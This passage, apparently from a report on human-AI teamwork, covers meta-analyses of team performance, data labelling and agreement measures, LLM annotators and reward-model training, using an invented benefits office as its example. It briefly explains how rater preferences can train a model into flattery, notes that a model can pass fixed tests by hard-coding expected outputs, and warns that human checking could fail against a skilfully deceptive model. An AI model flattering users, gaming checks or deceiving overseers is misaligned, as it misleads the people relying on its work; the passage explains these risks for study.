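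*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) does the same kind of analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the results change as new papers appear. The figures here come from the October 2026 release, whose experiments hardly overlap with those in the 2024 paper.

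Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 effect sizes | 420 papers, 1,955 effect sizes |
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
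| Team compared with person alone | 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |
| Dividing the task into parts | No significant difference, from 4 effect sizes | More augmentation and more synergy |
| Explanations from the AI | No significant difference | More augmentation |

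On average, then, people did better with AI than without it, but the better of the two, person or AI, would have done better still alone. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 does not show that generative AI has made teams worse, because the intervals for the two figures overlap a good deal. The newer figure, −0.35, shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments from the 54 behind it.

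Fewer than 9% of the effect sizes in the update can be used to test for synergy, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI system alone. Those experiments can show that the AI helped people, but not that people improved on the AI's performance alone. The experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together may also be unusual in other ways.

Results also varied widely around these averages. In both analyses, sampling error explained less than 10% of the variation between results, so neither average reliably predicts what would happen in a particular office. In both, smaller experiments tended to report more augmentation, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. There is less evidence of this for synergy.

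People checked little of the automated update's work, which is a weakness. Its agents, built on GPT models, looked through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each of three steps (screening abstracts, judging full texts and extracting numbers), which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on a Claude model rechecked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is encouraging, but a sample of 30 papers with no errors is compatible with errors in about one paper in ten. Two AI models may also misread a confusing table in the same way. The update's broad agreement with the 2024 analysis, for which people collected the data, is a better reason to believe the main result than the audits.

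Relative skill made the biggest difference in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI system alone, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Augmentation, the team's gain over people working alone, showed the opposite pattern, at 0.74 when the AI was better and 0.40 when people were. An AI system much better than its users can therefore help them a great deal, while they make its results worse on average. The 2026 update also found far more augmentation where the AI was stronger.

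The type of task mattered too. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that on decision tasks, where people chose between options or gave a number, teams did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone, with an effect size of −0.27. On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, teams did better than either alone, with an effect size of 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two task types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that a person can leave to the machine.

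This explanation is hard to separate from relative skill. In the 2026 update, the AI systems beat people by a wide margin on decisions but performed about as well as people on creation tasks. So a good result on creation tasks may come less from the nature of creative work than from people and AI being more evenly matched.

### The ceiling on a team's score

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the role of relative skill with an experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong. Participants saw an item and the AI's answer, sometimes with a note on how accurate the AI was for items of that type, before giving their own answer. On two of the tasks, classifying images of birds and detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and the team scored 90%. On the reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was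 worse than the AI alone.

If people and AI make their mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 5.1% of the birds (27% of 19%), so at least one would be right on 94.9%. On the reviews, both would be wrong in 27% of 45% of cases, so at least one would be right in 87.9%. These are the highest accuracies possible for a team that has to settle on one of the two answers. To reach them, the team would have to choose correctly every time one party was right and the other wrong.

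| | Bird images | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 59% | 40% |
| Only the person right | 22% | 15% |
| Only the AI right | 14% | 33% |
| Neither right | 5% | 12% |
| Ceiling | 94.9% | 87.9% |
| Actual team score | 90% | 69% |

If the bird team kept every answer that both parties got right, its 90% score means it chose correctly in about 31 of the 36 cases per hundred where only one party was right. The review team chose correctly in about 29 of 48 such cases. It would have got 24 right by tossing a coin and 33 by always following the AI.

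The review team did worse partly because the AI was right more than two-thirds of the time when only one party was right. A person who overruled it on a hunch would therefore usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the bird task, when only one party was right, it was the person about 61% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues also suspect that people who are worse at a task are worse at judging when to trust their own answer. That is plausible, since noticing a misjudged review takes some knowledge of fake reviews. But the two tasks differ in many ways besides the participants' skill, so the experiment doesn't prove it.

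The ceiling is uncertain because people and AI rarely make mistakes independently. A blurred photograph, for example, is hard for both. If the weaker party also missed every case the stronger one missed, the ceiling would fall to 81% for the birds and 73% for the reviews, and a team that only chose between their two answers could do no better than the stronger party alone. If people and AI found different cases difficult, the ceiling would be higher than if their mistakes were independent.

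For the benefits office, overlapping mistakes are the more likely problem. The tool learned from caseworkers' decisions, so it may miss the same errors they do. Two parties that fail on different claims can achieve more together than two individually more accurate ones that fail on the same claims. To check for overlap, the office would need to compare the tool's answers with the caseworkers' claim by claim, because overall accuracy scores don't show which claims each got wrong.

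A team can sometimes exceed the ceiling because it can combine evidence instead of choosing between two finished answers. For example, a caseworker may have information from a phone call and a tool may have a payroll record, and an error may become apparent only when the two are combined.

### What might bring teams closer to it

People may choose badly between their own answer and the AI's because nobody has told them how their earlier choices turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the main task. The bird and review experiment did not tell them. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 items with no practice.

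Studies that gave this feedback had an average synergy of 0.12, and those that did not averaged −0.17. The estimated difference was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence is weak. The evidence was stronger in studies where the AI also explained its answers. Synergy in those studies was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the estimate with feedback rests on only 24 effect sizes and the true value could be zero. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Otherwise, a plausible explanation may persuade them to follow a wrong answer.

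None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others as part of the experiment, so something else about the studies that provided feedback may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary whether participants get feedback. In three studies with data on each item, they also found that people learned to agree with a better AI over time if they had useful signals about when it was right. Agreeing with a better AI will only raise the team to the AI's level, so to do better, people must also learn where the AI fails.

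The re-analysis may help explain why the two larger analyses differ on the effect of explanations. The 2024 analysis found almost the same results with and without explanations. The 2026 update found more augmentation when people were given explanations, but it doesn't report a similar gain in synergy. If explanations lead people to accept more answers from an AI that is better than they are, augmentation will rise even if people become no better at spotting its mistakes. It may also be that a generative model's written reasons are easier to check than the explanations in earlier experiments. We can't yet tell from the data which of these possibilities is right.

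The disagreement about dividing the work comes mostly from how few experiments have tested it. In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected how an AI system weighed the details of a patient's case. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, a model classified the images on which it predicted it would be more accurate than a person, and people classified the rest. The team was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI system. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

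The 2026 update, which includes more such experiments, links division of labour to higher augmentation and higher synergy. The synergy result is not very secure (p = 0.031), because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for multiple tests, and they treat it as a hypothesis for future experiments. Dividing a task also helps only if each party gets the part it is better at, as the summaries illustrate.

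Most of these experiments also fall within a narrow range of possible designs. Berger and colleagues counted 283 of the 370 effect sizes in the 2024 analysis where the system offered one answer, and another 85 where it offered several. In only two did the system act unless the person vetoed it. All the experiments took place in a laboratory or online. The evidence is therefore mostly about levels 2 to 4 of the old scale. It offers little guidance on the 48-hour rule for refusal letters, and even less on agents that carry out long tasks alone.

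For the benefits office, the most promising arrangement is to have the tool search all the claims and caseworkers do what it cannot, such as phoning claimants and finding out why a rent figure looks wrong. A caseworker who only looks at the same form and second-guesses the score is like the people judging hotel reviews. Caseworkers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. They find out the truth about many flagged claims by investigating them, but they will learn about errors in the other 900 only if someone shows them the results of the random sample.

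Even if the office finds that the tool alone would make fewer mistakes than the tool and its caseworkers together, it may still have reason to keep the caseworkers. An average score counts a wrongly refused claim and a small overpayment as one mistake each, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. They add that augmentation is the relevant test where law or ethics rules out full automation.

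## Collecting and labelling data

If the benefits tool has inherited caseworkers' blind spots, the problem lies in which claims the provider collected and how people labelled them, so asking caseworkers to read flagged claims more carefully won't help. *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2020) describes making a model as a "chain of trust" that begins with data collection, since bias that enters there can carry through to the results. People and machines now share every step of collecting and labelling data.

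| Step | What people decide | What machines now do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Which places, years and kinds of case to include | Crawl websites, copy records from databases, generate synthetic examples |
| Filtering | What makes a record unusable | Remove duplicates, find missing or inconsistent values |
| Writing instructions | What each label means and how to treat borderline cases | Apply draft rules to sample cases, which can expose gaps |
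| Labelling | Which label fits | Choose what people label next, suggest labels, or label alone |
| Settling disagreements | Whose judgement prevails | Count or weight votes, list the disputed cases |
| Documenting | What later users need to know | Log sources, versions and who labelled what |

### Choosing and filtering

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, start by using programs called crawlers to copy text from enormous numbers of web pages. The benefits tool's provider would start with old case files. If it took five years of claims from three city offices, the files would include few seasonal farm workers, however many claims there were. The files would also record errors only where someone had looked for them. If caseworkers had checked self-employed people more often, the files would record more errors by self-employed people, even if everyone made mistakes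 at the same rate.

Machines do much of the cleaning, but Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, explain why people still have to help. Two databases may each have a field called "income", for example, and only someone who knows the offices may realise that one records it before tax and the other after. A filter can also do harm while working as intended. If it discards incomplete forms, it will remove more claims from people who struggle with forms, who are the people the tool most needs data about.

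A provider that lacks examples of an unusual case can have a language model write some. These may fill a gap someone has noticed, but they are unlikely to contain mistakes nobody thought of. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) cites a 2023 finding that models trained on synthetic examples did worse on more subjective tasks.

In active learning, the software chooses what people label next, which reduces the labelling needed for training. But the claims it chooses are unusually hard, so testing the tool on them would give a misleading estimate of its accuracy. The provider therefore needs a separate random sample for testing.

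### Instructions and agreement

Labelling instructions have to settle unclear cases, and people have to be able to apply them. A caseworker told to "mark every claim that contains an error" needs to know whether to mark a claim that asks for too little money, or one with a correct rent figure but no receipt. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms, to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's rules, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

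To test its instructions, the provider can have two caseworkers label the same claims separately. The share of claims on which they agree is a poor measure, because two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each used "error" as often as they actually did but chose the claims at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

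In an invented set of 100 claims, both caseworkers mark 40 as "error" and another 40 as "no error", so they agree on 80%. They disagree on the other 20, and each marks ten of those as "error". Each therefore uses "error" for half the claims, so by chance they would both choose "error" for 25% and both choose "no error" for 25%, agreeing on 50% in total. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

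In a second set of 100 claims, both mark 2 as "error" and 90 as "no error". They disagree on the other 8, with each marking 4 of them as "error". They agree on 92%, but each uses "error" 6 times, so chance agreement is 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94, or about 0.887. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), which is only 0.29.

The second result is worse because the exercise is meant to find errors. When one caseworker marked an error, the other agreed 80% of the time in the first set and a third of the time in the second. A caseworker who marked all 100 claims "no error" without reading them would have agreed with either of the two on 94%, but with a kappa of zero.

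But kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. The 0.29 depends on the ten claims that at least one person marked as an error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.65. That overlaps with the first set's interval of 0.44 to 0.76, so the provider should have more claims labelled before it blames the instructions. Researchers with more than two labellers use related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which they interpret in much the same way.

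### Disputed and mistaken labels

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists several causes of low agreement between annotators, including untrained workers, unclear instructions and subjective questions. Training and clearer rules can fix some of these. But suppose a claimant's boyfriend stays four nights a week, and two caseworkers disagree about whether he lives there. The provider could clarify the rule and ask both to label similar claims again. If they still disagree, and each is consistent and can give a good reason, they are probably judging the case differently rather than making mistakes. The provider should then keep both labels, or ask whoever is responsible for benefit policy to decide.

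The usual shortcut is a majority vote. Wang and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to workers with more skill or a better reputation. That makes sense if the provider has measured skill independently. If it measures skill by how often a worker agrees with everyone else, these methods may give less weight to the only caseworker who understands farm incomes.

Experts do not always produce a clear answer either. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had one radiologist and two trainees grade 50 knee X-rays for arthritis. The X-rays came from a public collection, where half of them were labelled healthy and half arthritic. The three experts' agreement on whether each knee was arthritic, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.38. After discussion, they gave 23 of the 50 X-rays a grade that means the signs of arthritis are doubtful.

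Widely used datasets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller found labelling errors in the test sets of ten well-known datasets and showed that correcting them could change which model scored highest.

Baltay and colleagues found that the choice of labels can also change how well a human-AI team appears to perform. They asked 51 high-school students to classify the X-rays with and without help from a model trained on the same collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. Measured against the experts' labels on the 27 clear images, it rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent gain came from the doubtful images.

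Twenty-seven images are too few to rule out a real benefit, and three experts who often disagreed are an imperfect standard. But the benefits office runs the same risk if it tests its tool against old decisions like those the tool learned from. The test would mark a caseworker right for following the tool in repeating an old mistake, and wrong for catching it. The office's second reader, who already works without seeing the scores, should not see the old decisions either.

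### Language models as annotators

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science, and 85 of them recommended it, at least under some conditions. Some of the change happened without employers' knowledge. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that a large share of the crowdworkers they had hired to summarise texts were using a chatbot to do it.

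Whether the models are good enough depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same instructions as experts in finance, law and biomedicine, and compared their labels with the experts' on 1,000 items. The best standard model working alone matched the experts' labels about 69% of the time on average, but less than 50% on one legal task and more than 80% on another. Newer models would probably do better. When three models discussed their answers, accuracy improved and agreement became almost perfect, but they still agreed on some wrong answers, so high agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

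The provider also can't use average accuracy to decide whether a model should replace a person, because people don't perfectly match the experts or each other either. Calderon and colleagues proposed a test that leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that person's are closer to everyone else's. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

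*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea for projects in which different people label different items. The test measures agreement among three human labels for each item, then replaces one of the three with the model's label and measures again. It repeats this comparison on many random samples of the items. The model passes if the increase in disagreement is reliably less than 10%. For example, if agreement among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement after the swap must reliably stay below 0.44, which means agreement above 0.56.

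They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompting method, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, though more attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, but none passed on one about loneliness, where agreement was 0.90 among people and no higher than 0.61 on any panel that included a model.

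One of the image datasets had independent correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. That is reassuring, but the test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the people. It is also of little use when people barely agree, and Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2.

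The provider should test each question separately. When Calderon and colleagues had models assess photographs of skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape. Similarly, a model might be good at checking whether a rent figure matches a letter but bad at judging whether a claimant's explanation is believable. Where caseworkers hold different views for good reasons, a model can also pass by matching the majority view. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group if the aim is to represent all of them.

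Even a model that labels most items correctly can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose that 8% of claims contain an error among tenants and homeowners alike. A model finds all the errors, but it also wrongly marks 1% of the homeowners' correct claims and 5% of the tenants' as errors. It is over 95% accurate for both groups, yet its labels give error rates of 8.9% for homeowners and 12.6% for tenants. An office that trusted these labels might start checking tenants more often, even though the true rates are the same.

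Baumann and colleagues measured how often labels from models lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 models to redo the labelling for 37 tasks from published studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the new labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real difference than by showing one that didn't exist. The risk was no lower on tasks where people agreed with each other. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false positive rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, such a small sample will miss many real differences.

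Irrelevant details can also affect a model's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that a sentence saying a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted the labels by 12 to 13 percentage points. A well-known employer's name on a claim might have a similar effect. The provider could check by changing the name and running the same claims through the model again.

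### When people check suggested labels

A common compromise is to have the machine suggest labels and people correct them, but this risks automation bias. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who sorted remarks from community conversations into themes. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure was 81% to 87%. They didn't work any faster with suggestions, although this may be partly because they had to answer an extra question about them.

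The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better than it was. Its F1 score, which combines how many of the right labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right, was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Agreement among the people rose too, because they had all seen the same suggestions. A provider that reports a high kappa should therefore say whether its labellers worked from suggestions.

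Not every study finds such a problem. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that people who saw suggested labels for ambiguous videos matched the consensus about as well as people who did not. But this average could hide an effect, because good suggestions may have helped people as often as bad ones misled them. The themes in Schroeder and colleagues' study were also open to interpretation, and GPT-4 often interpreted them differently from people, so its suggestions had many chances to pull people away from their own views.

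The design of the checking task matters less than one might expect. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These workers rejected fewer figures, presumably to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Workers who liked AI accepted more of its errors than sceptics did, but this result is less certain because fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey about their attitudes.

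A safer method is to have people decide first. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own, and an expert then settled the disagreements. The model's labels revealed some things people had overlooked, such as a remark that implied the speaker was vegetarian. This method takes longer than correcting suggestions, but it gives the provider independent human labels and a check on them. The benefits office could do this for the claims it uses to test the tool, even if it can't do it for all claims.

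### The people who do the labelling

Caseworkers are unusual labellers because they are salaried and know the subject. Crowdworkers and staff at outsourcing companies do much of the labelling. Beck and colleagues paid £1.95 for checking ten tables, which took about nine minutes, not counting the instructions, or a little under £13 an hour. But *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text to make ChatGPT safer earned less than $2 an hour, and that some described lasting distress.

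There are strong moral reasons to pay people properly, but the evidence that higher pay produces better labels is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite several studies in which higher pay did not consistently improve quality. Time may matter more. In their experiment, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate once the analysis adjusted for other differences, although the simple correlation was close to zero. In 2025, people who rate the answers of Google's AI products told the *Guardian* that tight deadlines made them doubt the quality of their work.

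Workers also need to be able to object to a bad instruction. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), a study of companies that label images, describes how labellers set aside their own reading of an image in favour of what the client wanted. A provider that measured only agreement might mistake the resulting consensus for high quality. If the benefits office lends its caseworkers to the provider, it should give them time away from the queue and someone to tell when a rule makes no sense.

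### Records that support a claim about data

By the end of this stage, the provider should be able to give evidence that its data cover the people the tool will judge, that it handled their personal information properly, and that it can trace the source of each record and label. These claims are very hard to check later if nobody kept records at the time.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a proposal that Timnit Gebru and colleagues first published in 2018, offers a standard format for documenting a dataset. The dataset's makers answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what others should use it for, and who will maintain it. In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act will require something similar from providers of high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The data must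 be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases and gaps.

| Claim | Record that supports it | Related duty in Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Counts by region, household and type of income, next to the same counts for the office's own claimants | Make the data representative, and take account of the place and setting of use |
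| Privacy | The legal basis for using the files, the fields removed, and a log of who had access | Manage the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection |
| Provenance | The source of each claim, who or what labelled it, under which version of the instructions, and whether they saw a suggestion first | Manage how people or machines label, clean and update the data |

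A datasheet's accuracy depends on the honesty and memory of whoever filled it in. The office could ask the provider to pick 20 training claims at random and trace each one back to its source, with the original labels and any later changes. If the provider can't do this, the office has little reason to trust the datasheet's description of the rest.

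## Training with human and automated feedback

Once the provider has its labelled claims, people do little to train a claims-scoring model beyond choosing the type of model and perhaps suggesting what information it should use. The 2022 review by Wang and colleagues describes a system called Flock, in which crowdworkers proposed features that might predict the answer and an algorithm calculated how much weight to give each. A caseworker could similarly suggest comparing the rent with the income.

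A language model needs feedback for much longer. Its first training teaches it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, which makes it fluent but not especially helpful. Developers then shape its behaviour in a stage called post-training. Suppose the benefits tool includes a language model that drafts letters and answers caseworkers' questions. A caseworker writes that she thinks a claimant is lying about his rent, and asks what to do. Post-training largely determines whether the model praises her instincts and drafts a refusal, or points out that the landlord's letter supports the claimant.

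### From example answers to a reward model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT with feedback. Developers first train the model on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developers' system rates them, and the software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

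Training needs far more ratings than people could supply. A common solution, which Paul Christiano and colleagues demonstrated on simulated robots and video games in 2017, is to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. To collect data for it, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, because people find this easier than giving consistent marks out of ten.

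The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers connect these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B have the same reward, each wins half of the comparisons. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of them, and if it is higher by 2, A wins 88%.

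To fit the reward model, the software computes the probability P that the current rewards give to each choice the raters made. The penalty for that choice is −ln P, which is 0.31 if the model gave the winning answer a 73% chance and 1.31 if it gave it a 27% chance. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another. When both drafts of a letter are bad, the less bad one still gets the higher reward.

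The raters' biases end up in the rewards too. Suppose caseworkers compare many pairs of answers that are equally good except that one flatters the reader, and they choose the flattering answer in 55% of pairs. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), so the reward model learns to add about 0.2 for flattery. It would learn the same gap whether every caseworker chose the flattering answer 55% of the time or 55% of them always chose it and the rest never did.

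The developers then train the language model to earn high rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and multiply that penalty by a number, β, which they choose. In theory, the best result under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model was originally just as likely to give the flattering answer as the plain one, the gap of 0.2 has these effects:

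| β | How often the trained model gives the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model flatters as often as the raters chose flattery. With a weaker penalty, a slight preference for flattery in the raters' choices leads the model to flatter nearly every time, though none of the raters may have wanted that. Real training only approximates this result. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and so has the same bias.

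Optimisation also produces answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model may score some of them highly even though people would dislike them. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop training. The provider could ask caseworkers to compare the latest version's answers with those from a week earlier, without telling them which is which. If the reward is still rising but the caseworkers no longer prefer the newer answers, more training will probably do harm.

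### Handing the rating to machines

Comparing answers is slow and gets harder as models improve. A rater who knows no contract law cannot easily tell which of two confident answers about a contract is right. Developers have therefore automated much of this comparison.

In 2022, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one approach, called "constitutional AI". Its staff wrote a list of principles. A model drafted answers, criticised each draft against a principle and rewrote it, and the developers trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then chose between pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced those of human raters in judging harm.

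The benefits tool's provider could adopt the principle that a letter must not accuse a claimant of lying unless the file contains evidence of it. Caseworkers and claimants could read that principle and dispute it, which they could hardly do with thousands of separate choices by raters. But a model has to interpret the principle, and it may share the faults of the model it judges. If both models treat agreement as politeness, the judging model will reward flattery when it applies a principle about respect. The provider should test the judging model as it would any other machine labeller.

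For some tasks, a program can check the model's output without anyone's opinion. It can compare an answer with the known solution to a mathematical problem, or run a piece of code to see whether it passes its tests. For the benefits office, it could recalculate what a claimant is owed and check that the letter gives the right amount and appeal deadline. Flattery has no effect on such a check, and running it again costs almost nothing. However, the model is rewarded only for what the check measures. A model can pass a fixed set of software tests by writing code that only returns the expected outputs, and a letter can have the right amount and deadline and still be impossible to understand.

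When people still do the rating, a second model, called a critic, can point out possible faults before they choose. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to find bugs in code. It found many real bugs but also reported some that did not exist. People who worked with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

People still have a lot to decide under each of these methods:

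| Decision | AI feedback on written principles | Automatic checks | AI critics for human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | What the principles are, and which prevails when two conflict | What counts as success | How serious a fault must be to count against an answer |
| Tasks | Which prompts the model practises on | Which problems have an answer that a program can check | Which answers are hard enough to need a critic |
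| Graders | Which model compares the answers, and how closely it must agree with people | Who writes the checking program and looks for ways to cheat it | Which critic to use, and whether raters see its comments before or after they judge |
| Stopping | When people who read new answers see no further improvement | When scores rise only because the model has found a trick | When raters with the critic do no better than raters without it |

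### Evidence on AI help for raters

Early results for this kind of help were encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That is a sensible way to combine two sources of knowledge, but it involves little checking and will help less as models become able to answer whatever the raters can.

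They then ran two experiments on subjects few participants would know much about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they gave an initial answer, discussed it with an OpenAI model from 2023, and could then change their answer. The model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time.

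People scored 55% before talking with the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, so people would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, the person had got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. People did check the model's answers, but much of that checking depended on the model contradicting itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that it would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

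Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments. Those who read the arguments did better on questions the model had got wrong, but the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate on average, partly because the other group trusted a model that was usually right.

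The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, searching the web for about 20 minutes per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and 75% of these answers were right. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research to check its answer. People with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. That difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers had changed the instructions and were paying $15 for each correct answer.

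After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when the answer was wrong, and the bonus didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A caseworker might do the same if a model flagged a landlord's letter as forged because it had the wrong postcode and no signature. She would check the postcode, find that it was wrong, and feel surer that the letter was forged, even though the landlord could have mistyped it.

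The experiment can't show that confirmation bias was the whole cause, because everyone in the two main groups saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Misleading web pages could have had a similar effect. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without AI help scored 73%, and the two best of them beat all 106 of the others, but ten people are too few to conclude much from. GPT-4's help may also have been poor, since experts thought that only about 40% of the points on its lists would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. A newer model might do better.

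The provider should therefore not assume that a critic helps. It can test for augmentation and synergy using answers whose quality it already knows. Having the critic comment on both answers in each pair would also be sensible, because a similar arrangement helped people in the first experiment when the model was wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

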